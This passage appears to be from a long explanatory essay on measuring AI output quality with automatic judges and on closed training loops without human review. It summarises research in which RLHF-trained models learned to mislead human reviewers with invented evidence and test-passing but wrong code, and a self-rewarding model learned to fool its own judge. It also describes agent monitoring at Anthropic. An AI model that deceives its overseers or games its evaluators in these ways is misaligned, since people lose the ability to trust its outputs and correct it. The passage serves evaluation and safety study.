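Suppose reviewers pass 410 of 500 randomly chosen answers (82%) and the judge passes 396 of them (79.2%). The judge is 2.8 points too harsh. It passes 78% of the whole month's answers, so adding 2.8 points gives an estimate of 80.8%. This is lower than the reviewers' 82% because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the whole month's answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy.

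This works badly if the judge is poor, because its noise enters the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version, PPI++, which adds a weight that controls how much the judge affects the estimate. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate becomes the plain average of the human labels. The next table uses the best weight and assumes human labels for 500 randomly chosen answers, 10,000 judged answers and a true accuracy of 80%.

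| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | Judge with 95% on both |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.1 points (as good as 235 labels alone) | ±2.3 points (1,150 labels) |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points (735 labels) | ±1.9 points (1,650 labels) |

In each column, the value of prediction-powered inference equals the 500 labels plus the value of the corrected judge. At $6 a review, the weaker judge saves the company about $1,400 and the stronger one $6,900. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction formula.

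Results on real data are more modest than those in the right-hand column. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tried several forms of the method on a benchmark where the judge's raw pass rate was about 13 points off. These methods removed the error and produced intervals 16% to 20% narrower than labels alone. Getting intervals that narrow without a judge would take about 40% to 55% more labels. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts were narrower still, but they were centred on the wrong number.

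The correction formula still has one advantage. It works when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the month's traffic, provided the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference would be badly wrong with a balanced set like Husain and Shankar's, which has 45 of each, as Lee and colleagues show in simulations with mismatched sets. The corrected estimate is imprecise, though, at about 13 points either side for the weaker judge. So the bill company needs a balanced set to decide whether the judge is good enough to use, and a random set to estimate the month's accuracy.

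### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much a judge could ever save, however clever the statistics. They considered methods that are right on average and that see only the verdicts of the judge and the reviewers. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they proved that a judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

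where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this ceiling when the judge marks enough answers, so no better formula is waiting to be found.

The paper's main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the reviewers at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades gives correct answers. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

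The bill company's stronger judge has 95% sensitivity and specificity, so it agrees with reviewers 95% of the time. The assistant is right 80% of the time, so the condition doesn't hold, and the ceiling is 3.7. If the team improves the assistant until 96% of its answers are right, the judge becomes much less useful even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and its ceiling falls to 1.7. Of 10,000 answers, 400 are now wrong. The judge catches 380 of them but also fails 480 right answers, so most of its alarms are false.

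The limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to act as judge. Dorner and colleagues extend the proof to judges that make only a fraction of the model's mistakes, and the limit rises as that fraction falls. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at most quadruple the value of the labels. Some tasks are also much easier to check than to do, so a judge may be excellent at checking an answer it could not have written. The proof also covers any cheap marker whose verdicts can be wrong, including poorly instructed crowdworkers.

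Dorner and colleagues tested the leading models of 2024 as judges on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two except where a leading model marked a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the gain, but it still stayed below two when the model being marked was stronger than the judge.

A high agreement rate is not enough to rank models by the judge's raw scores. A judge that agrees with reviewers 95% of the time could misstate a model's accuracy by up to 5 points in either direction, so its raw scores are certain to put two models in the right order only if they differ by more than 10 points. The order of ten leading models changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the multiple-choice questions right, marked their answers. It counted better models' right answers as wrong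 when it couldn't answer the questions correctly itself.

### Comparing two versions

Teams usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. When they apply the correction formula to the new version, they can reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the old version's answers only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

Suppose a new version of the bill assistant writes smoother explanations, and the judge now catches only 50% of its wrong answers instead of 70%. The new version is slightly worse, with 78% of its answers right. The judge passes 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 81.2% of them. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.812 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 85%. The company would release the new version believing it is 5 points better, when it is 2 points worse. The judge's error rates are especially likely to shift like this if the team has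 tuned the assistant against the judge.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The test has known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true difference in accuracy. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

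| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, a separate set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, a separate set for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

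In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared calibration set made it look 33 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, with half as many labels, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap.

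The mathematics results are in some ways more worrying. The difference in the judge's J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet using a shared calibration set still produced a confident verdict on two models that were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J as warning signs, not as proof that a comparison is safe. Teams should publish both with intervals, say whether the models shared a calibration set, and weaken their claims when J is low.

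The bill company therefore has to pay for labels on a random sample of each version's answers, which doubles the cost of a comparison from $3,000 to $6,000 at 500 labels a version. Between releases, it can reuse the old error rates to track the same assistant from month to month, which is the use that best suits the correction formula.

### How well judges match people in 2026

Published comparisons of automatic judges with people are the best guide to whether a judge is worth building, and the most useful ones also measure how well people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts marked models' attempts to discover scientific laws. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people decided whether a model's reply broke a given rule in a rubric of undesirable behaviour. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared judges with experts on model-written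 literature surveys, and in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) two experts scored emotional support from chatbots.

| Task | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws: is the law valid? | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Scientific laws: did the model memorise it? | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Did the reply break the rule? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Literature surveys | 0.65 | 0.70 |
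| Emotional support, three qualities | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

These results are the strongest evidence for judges. On these tasks a judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does, and replacing one expert on a panel with a judge would make little difference to the results. The scientific-law study is especially convincing because the judge agreed well with each of the five experts, so one lenient expert can't explain the result. The emotional-support figures need more care because the judge's kappa there measures agreement with the average of two experts. That average is steadier than either expert alone, so a judge can score higher than the experts do with each other without being better than they are.

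These kappas also give a rough estimate of how many human labels a judge could save. When the judge and the reviewers pass about the same share of answers, kappa is close to the correlation ρ in Dorner and colleagues' formula. A kappa of 0.71 on pass-or-fail verdicts would then at most halve the number of human labels the team has to pay for.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide large differences between questions. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on newly coined Korean words, with Claude Opus 5 as the main judge and a GPT model marking Claude's own answers. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.85 on answers given from the word alone, and 0.57 on definitions given after seeing the word in use. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis.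 Kappa with the clinical consensus ranged from 0.97, on whether the reply failed to refer the user for help, to 0.34, on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 overall, no better than the best judge alone (0.75).

A judge's measured agreement also depends on whose labels it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one study it covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The bill company would be choosing between these two standards, perhaps without noticing, when it decided whose labels to use.

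Judges do much worse at predicting which of two answers a person will prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with the choices developers had made between two pieces of code. They asked each judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and set aside the cases in which its choice changed. In the remaining cases, the best judge for each kind of task agreed with developers 68% of the time on code completion, 67% on chat and 56% on edits, which is 6 to 18 points above guessing. When they counted the changed choices as errors instead, the scores of the general-purpose models fell by 8 to 24 points.

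Some of the disagreement was systematic, with judges preferring longer explanations of code in chat and developers preferring shorter ones. Models trained specifically as judges did not reliably beat general-purpose ones. People did better than the judges. On a sample of 30 comparisons for each task, the majority vote of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time on completion, 70% on chat and 67% on edits. The strongest judges in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are more than a year old, and current models may have narrowed the gap.

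Results for general chat are similar. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the same one of two chatbot replies as people did 68% of the time. If people choose each side about equally often, the correlation is about 0.37, and adding the judge's predictions helps at most as much as collecting 15% more human labels. A team that wants to know which explanation customers prefer would therefore still need to get most of its evidence from customers.

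Agreement of 68% with experts can be a good result where the experts themselves disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge and five experts compared 10 pairs of model-written research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, and it sided with the majority on 8 pairs. The sample is small, so the judge's true rate of agreement with individual experts could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

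Language is another weak point. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had people label errors in 12,500 code comments that five models had written in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Automatic judges agreed with the human labels better than any other automatic method, but they were too critical overall, their results varied from one language to another, and they missed important errors of grammar and meaning. If the bill company starts answering customers in Polish, a judge it calibrated on English answers needs new labels from someone who reads Polish.

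## When a loop can run without people

An automatic judge still depends on people, because only their labels reveal its mistakes. A team could go further by writing its criteria, starting the loop and looking at no outputs or scores until it finishes. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People are too slow to judge as many outputs as models now produce.
2. People's verdicts are unreliable, so a team loses little by giving them up.
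3. Something else can tell right answers from wrong ones.

People are slow and unreliable, which is a reason to want a closed loop, but the loop will work only if something else can mark the answers. Without a replacement, the bill company would save its $60,000 a month but have 10,000 unmarked answers.

### Whether people are too slow

Models now write 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, reports that the bottleneck has shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

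Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is a more extreme case. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two systems. One checks actions before an agent takes them. It covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. At the bill reviewer's pace, reading all 100,000 would take 250 people working full time, while reading 50 would take one person five hours.

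People can't label every answer, but labelling is the only one of their four roles in the loop where the work grows with volume, and even there a sample is often enough. A reviewer who labels 500 random answers can estimate the assistant's accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points, whether it gives 10,000 answers a month or 10 million. Writing criteria and approving a release take the same work however many answers there are.

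Delay is a better reason than volume for leaving people out. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that within 88 hours the agents proved the equations sometimes do. A two-day wait for reviewers partway through would have lengthened the run by more than half. When waiting would slow a run that much, a team will want to put people at the beginning and the end.

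### Whether people's verdicts are unreliable

Experts often disagree about open-ended outputs. The five experts who compared model-written research reports disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs, and the two who scored emotional support had a kappa of only 0.40 on one quality. Disagreement persists even after training and screening. OpenAI's contractors, whose rankings trained its instruction-following models in 2022, had passed a screening test, yet pairs of them preferred the same output only about 73% of the time.

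Some of this disagreement is random error, which a team can reduce by collecting several verdicts. Suppose each contractor matches a shared standard with probability q and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If two people agree 73% of the time, the chance q that each is right is about 84%, and a majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time. This assumes that people share a standard for what is right. If they simply like different things, a vote only shows which preference is more common.

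Voting also can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can produce such mistakes. In one task, a small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests.

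For each task, people judged answers that the model gave before and after training to 250 questions, without knowing which version had written each answer. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people were wrong.

| Task and training score | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
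| Reading, reward model trained on votes from a chat site | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it isolates the effect of a more persuasive answer. In the second row, people were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

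The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle causal errors. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model's programs often passed those tests but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to deceive.

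The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the numbers may not apply to a tariff expert who has six minutes per bill. The known answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions well under those conditions.

This evidence is also awkward for the closed-loop argument because the training scores came from reward models and two unit tests, the kind of automatic signal a closed loop would use. People judged outputs only after training, and they failed to notice that the loop had gone wrong. The experiment gives equally good reason to distrust a quick human check after training and an automatic score that copies quick human verdicts.

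One option is to give reviewers better help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to write comments on faulty code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases when the bugs had occurred naturally. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports, so human reviewers still made the reviews more accurate.

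In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked facts more accurately overall with an AI assistant. Using either the model's or the person's verdict, depending on the model's confidence, also gave better results than using one of them throughout. But people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. For the bill company, this suggests a page that shows the tariff rows and hides the judge's opinion until the reviewer has recorded a label.

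### Tasks ranked by how well a machine can mark them

Whether anything can replace people's verdicts depends on the task. The table lists tasks by how reliably machines mark them, from most to least.

| What marks the output | What it can miss | Nearest case for the bill assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | The theorem may not mean what people intended | None |
| A known answer | Wrong steps that happen to reach the right answer | A stored bill for which a reviewer has worked out the total |
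| Unit tests | Any case the tests don't cover | A check that units times rate gives the stated sum |
| A judge with a written rubric | Anything the rubric leaves out, and anything the judge misreads | Whether the answer mentions a refund deadline |
| Taste | There may be no right answer to miss | Whether the customer likes the explanation |

This order has little to do with how hard the tasks are. Proving a theorem is much harder than writing a pleasant letter, but a program can reliably check only the proof. That helps explain why models have advanced so quickly in mathematics.

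With a proof checker, a model can make millions of attempts without a person watching. In 2026 this method produced computer-checked proofs of results that would have taken mathematicians many years to formalise. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the most widely used proof checker. Proof checkers can also have faults. In August 2026, developers described a *soundness bug* in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof.

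A model can also train for long runs without people labeling its outputs if the correct answers are known. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example, and *LongZero* (2026) calls this approach the standard recipe for reasoning since R1-Zero. Someone still has to write the answer key, and it checks only the final answer.

Unit tests can miss errors in behavior they don't cover. In the programming experiment above, each problem came with about 34 tests, but training used only the two simplest, to imitate how people check programs. People liked the resulting programs more, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Even if a change passes a full set of tests, a maintainer who reads it may reject it.

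With a written rubric, the marker is a judge, and its errors depend on the criteria and the question. Ye and Benton's experiments on stories and research plans are a fair measure of how well this works. Training on a weak model's scores gave less than half of the possible gain until a stronger expert's critiques corrected them. The judges at the bottom of the table, which matched people's choices between chat replies 68% of the time, were predicting taste, and a loop that trained on their choices would learn the judges' taste rather than people's.

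Most products combine several of these levels. The bill company could let a loop run alone on sums and stored totals, but not on explanations. A loop that improves only the sums may make the explanations worse without anyone noticing.

### Practice questions that no person wrote

Training on questions with known answers uses up the questions, and people have written a limited number of good ones. In *self-play*, a model writes its own practice tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) bases these tasks on short computer programs, because running a program gives the answer.

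One model both proposes tasks and solves them. As the proposer, it writes a program and an input. The system runs the program to confirm that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time, and stores the output as the answer. As the solver, the model then attempts one of three kinds of task, and the system checks its answer by running code. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so that 5 gives 13. In *deduction*, the solver gets the program and the input 5 and must predict 13. In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output 13 and must find an input that produces 13. In *induction*, it gets pairs such as 5 and 13, or 6 and 15, with a short description, and must write the program.

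The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails. For example, a task that the solver gets right one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can only just do, and the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

The loop needs no outside questions or labels, but people still chose programs as the subject and wrote the rules for a valid task. The model had also learned from a large body of human text before the loop began.

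*R-Zero* (2025) has no such external check. It trains two copies of a model together. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics questions that the other, the solver, should get right about half the time. The answer key is the solver's most frequent answer to each question. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the key's accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. A solver that trains on a key with that many errors will eventually learn its own mistakes.

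Researchers have since extended self-play to more open-ended tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) notes that earlier methods often did badly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. It trains search agents on questions that a proposer writes and whose answers the system can verify. These agents match or beat strong ones trained on human-written questions. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops alongside the challenger and solver. As such work moves away from code and facts, it depends more on the model's own evaluation of its answers.

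### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can improve by training on its own judgments. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on scores from an unchanged copy of itself. The copy received the question and the final answer, without commentary that might bias its judgments, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

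The researchers began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 7 × 3 − 2 to make 19. They wrote four versions of the judge's instructions. At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every version. As training went on, the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed under three of them, and its real performance collapsed while its score stayed high. This did not happen under the fourth and most explicit version, where the model gained about 20% over its starting level, as much as with a code check.

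The researchers knew which instructions had failed because they ran Countdown's code check alongside the judge. On a task without such a check, all four runs would have looked successful. People also wrote the stricter instructions, so the loop ran without people only after they had tested it on a task where they could check the answers.

The second task was integration, where finding an answer is hard but checking it is fairly easy, because differentiating it should give back the original expression. On simple integrals, the judge was wrong about 10% of the time in each direction, and the model improved anyway. The earlier equation for a judge's pass rate helps explain why. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the judge shrinks every real gain to 0.8 of its size but doesn't reverse it, so training still improves the model on average. This holds only while the error rates stay constant.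 Here the share of wrong answers that passed rose gradually during training, which suggests that the model was starting to find errors the judge misses.

In the full version, the model also generated its own practice problems, about 9,000 variants of questions from the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. It reached 43% on the competition's qualifying exam, an 8% improvement, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has 20 questions, so the gain is less than two questions even if the 8% means percentage points, and the lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of a question. The scores then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which never improved, and suggest training the model and the judge together.

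A better judge allowed a bigger gain. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50% to 67%, and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems itself, so a judge can train a model to outperform it, provided that checking is easier than solving. That is true of integrals, but probably not of explanations of electricity bills, because a judge that can't tell what confuses customers is no better at judging explanations than at writing them.

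### Whether a model can correct itself

A closed loop would be simpler still if a model could reread its work and fix it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models couldn't do this reliably. GPT-3.5 answered 75.9% of school mathematics problems correctly. After the researchers asked it twice to review its answers and try again, it scored 74.7%, because it changed right answers to wrong ones slightly more often than the reverse. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 scored 84.3%. It could often find a better answer once told that its first one was wrong, but it couldn't reliably recognize its own mistakes.

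Training improved models' ability to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had a Gemini model attempt each problem twice and rewarded it according to known answers. Before training, its second attempts at competition mathematics scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and afterwards they scored 4.4 points higher. The following year, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to stop, recheck and revise its steps during training, although its reward covered only the final result and the format. The self-judging runs on integrals went further, because the correcting signal came from a copy of the model.

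The 2023 result is therefore out of date as a general claim about models, but its explanation has held up well. Nearly all the progress has come on tasks where something outside the model's reasoning could check the answers, either during training or while the model worked. An agent that writes a Lean proof, for example, gets an error message when a step fails and can try another. By contrast, Ye and Benton's attempt to improve short stories by rewriting prompts made no progress.

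The bill assistant has the same problem on a small scale. If it has charged all 310 units at 28 cents and the team asks it to check its work, it will probably multiply again and confirm $98.80. The $6 error comes from the tariff lookup, so the team should make the assistant repeat that step, which would give it information it didn't have, rather than the sum.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

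Proof checkers are the best case for loops without people, but they guarantee only that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement matches what they had in mind, and this kind of work is likely to remain everywhere else.

Xena gives a two-line example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it, so this mistake would be noticed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a model can prove it and appear to have finished.

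Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole paper.

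Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills thousands of pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by a model. An expert reading 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours to read them. As of November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

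People did this work in public for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the force that binds atomic nuclei, and proving that it is mathematically sound is half of a famous prize problem. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took on the checking. In early November they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

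By November 25 they had found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had built was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues say that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. The bill company's arithmetic check has the same weakness, since it accepts a total of $98.80 without establishing that the sum used the right rate.

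The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. Proof checkers don't check this. Mathematicians objected to the committee's cautious decision to withhold the material, and Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait until after the Lean version. The committee has since released everything it holds, with the unchecked items marked, and will not delay future releases until physicists have agreed on a policy.

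Checking the statement once may not be enough either, because definitions change as libraries develop, and a library can still compile after a definition no longer means what its users think. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large libraries of formal mathematics to prove a well-known conjecture. Guu calls the accumulation of unchecked meanings "semantic debt" and sees no substitute for having maintainers and experts read the definitions, although that is expensive.

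People also decide whether a result matters. Lean accepts a valid proof of a trivial identity just as it accepts one of a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for decades. After the Yang–Mills announcement, the physicist's blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) discussed what the result is good for. A loop that generated and proved its own theorems would need a way to judge what results are good for before it started, or it would produce many true statements that nobody wants.

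With formal proof, people no longer label outputs, but they still set criteria and give approval. This is worthwhile because the committee does its work once per theorem, while the agents may make millions of attempts. It is less worthwhile when each criterion applies to only a few outputs, as with unusual tariffs, because people then do nearly as much work as before.

### How far the laboratories have gone

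AI companies have a strong interest in fully automating their own research, and several reported on their progress in late 2026. In October, Google found that models were automating some parts of its AI research, but that people remained involved and there was no significant acceleration overall. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People are still part of the research in both accounts, but the two are hard to reconcile unless the models' help grew quickly in between or Kavukcuoglu was counting help that didn't speed up the research overall.

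At OpenAI, models can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and intends it to work under human supervision too.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most detailed estimate of how much model development AI does. According to IT之家, the company took about 15,000 model development tasks from July 2026 staff records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude, Anthropic's model, studied how people and models did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.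 By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

The 26% is a rater's estimate, so its accuracy depends on the rater's errors. If the rater recognised 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly counted 10% of the rest, the true share would be 20%. But the February figure was under 1%. If the company used the same rater in both months, it can't have wrongly counted 10% of the rest in February, though it may make more mistakes now that more tasks are borderline. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact level.

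Even work that Claude leads is not a closed loop in the sense used here, because a person supervises it, but outsiders can't easily tell how closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

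## How loops without people go wrong

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many answers are right, because the correction formula removes its errors on average. This stops working once a program starts changing the assistant to raise the judge's score. The program keeps the highest-scoring version, which may have scored highest because its answers are better or because the judge misses more of its mistakes. Errors that would cancel out in a single measurement can therefore build up over many rounds.

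### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

The bill company's judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 80% of the assistant's answers are right. Suppose an optimiser rewrites the prompt to raise the judge's pass rate. A new prompt that raises true accuracy by 1 point raises the pass rate by 0.6 points. If accuracy stays the same but the judge passes 31% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the pass rate rises by 0.2 points, because one answer in five is wrong. Letting through 3 points more of the wrong answers therefore raises the score as much as 1 point of real accuracy. It is hard to get the assistant to read tariffs properly but easy to add a line telling it to cite a clause and sound certain, so the optimiser may well find a prompt that gets more wrong answers passed before it finds one that improves accuracy.

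Suppose that after several rounds the judge's specificity has fallen from 70% to 50%, the same fall that distorted the earlier comparison of two versions, while true accuracy is still 80%. The judge now passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of answers, up from 78%. The team corrects this figure with the old error rates and gets (0.82 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 87%. It reports a gain of 7 points, although accuracy hasn't changed. The judge also now passes 1,000 wrong answers a month instead of 600.

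| Judge's specificity after tuning | True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy according to the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 82% | 87% |
| 30% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 0% | 80% | 92% | 103% |

A team that looked only at the scores would not notice a problem until the last row, which shows an impossible 103%. With new labels on the tuned version, the team would find the problem much earlier. About 100 of 500 random answers are wrong, which is enough to measure specificity to within about 10 points and tell 50% from 70%. With 100 random answers, only about 20 are wrong, and the margin grows to 22 points.

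### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the larger reward model.

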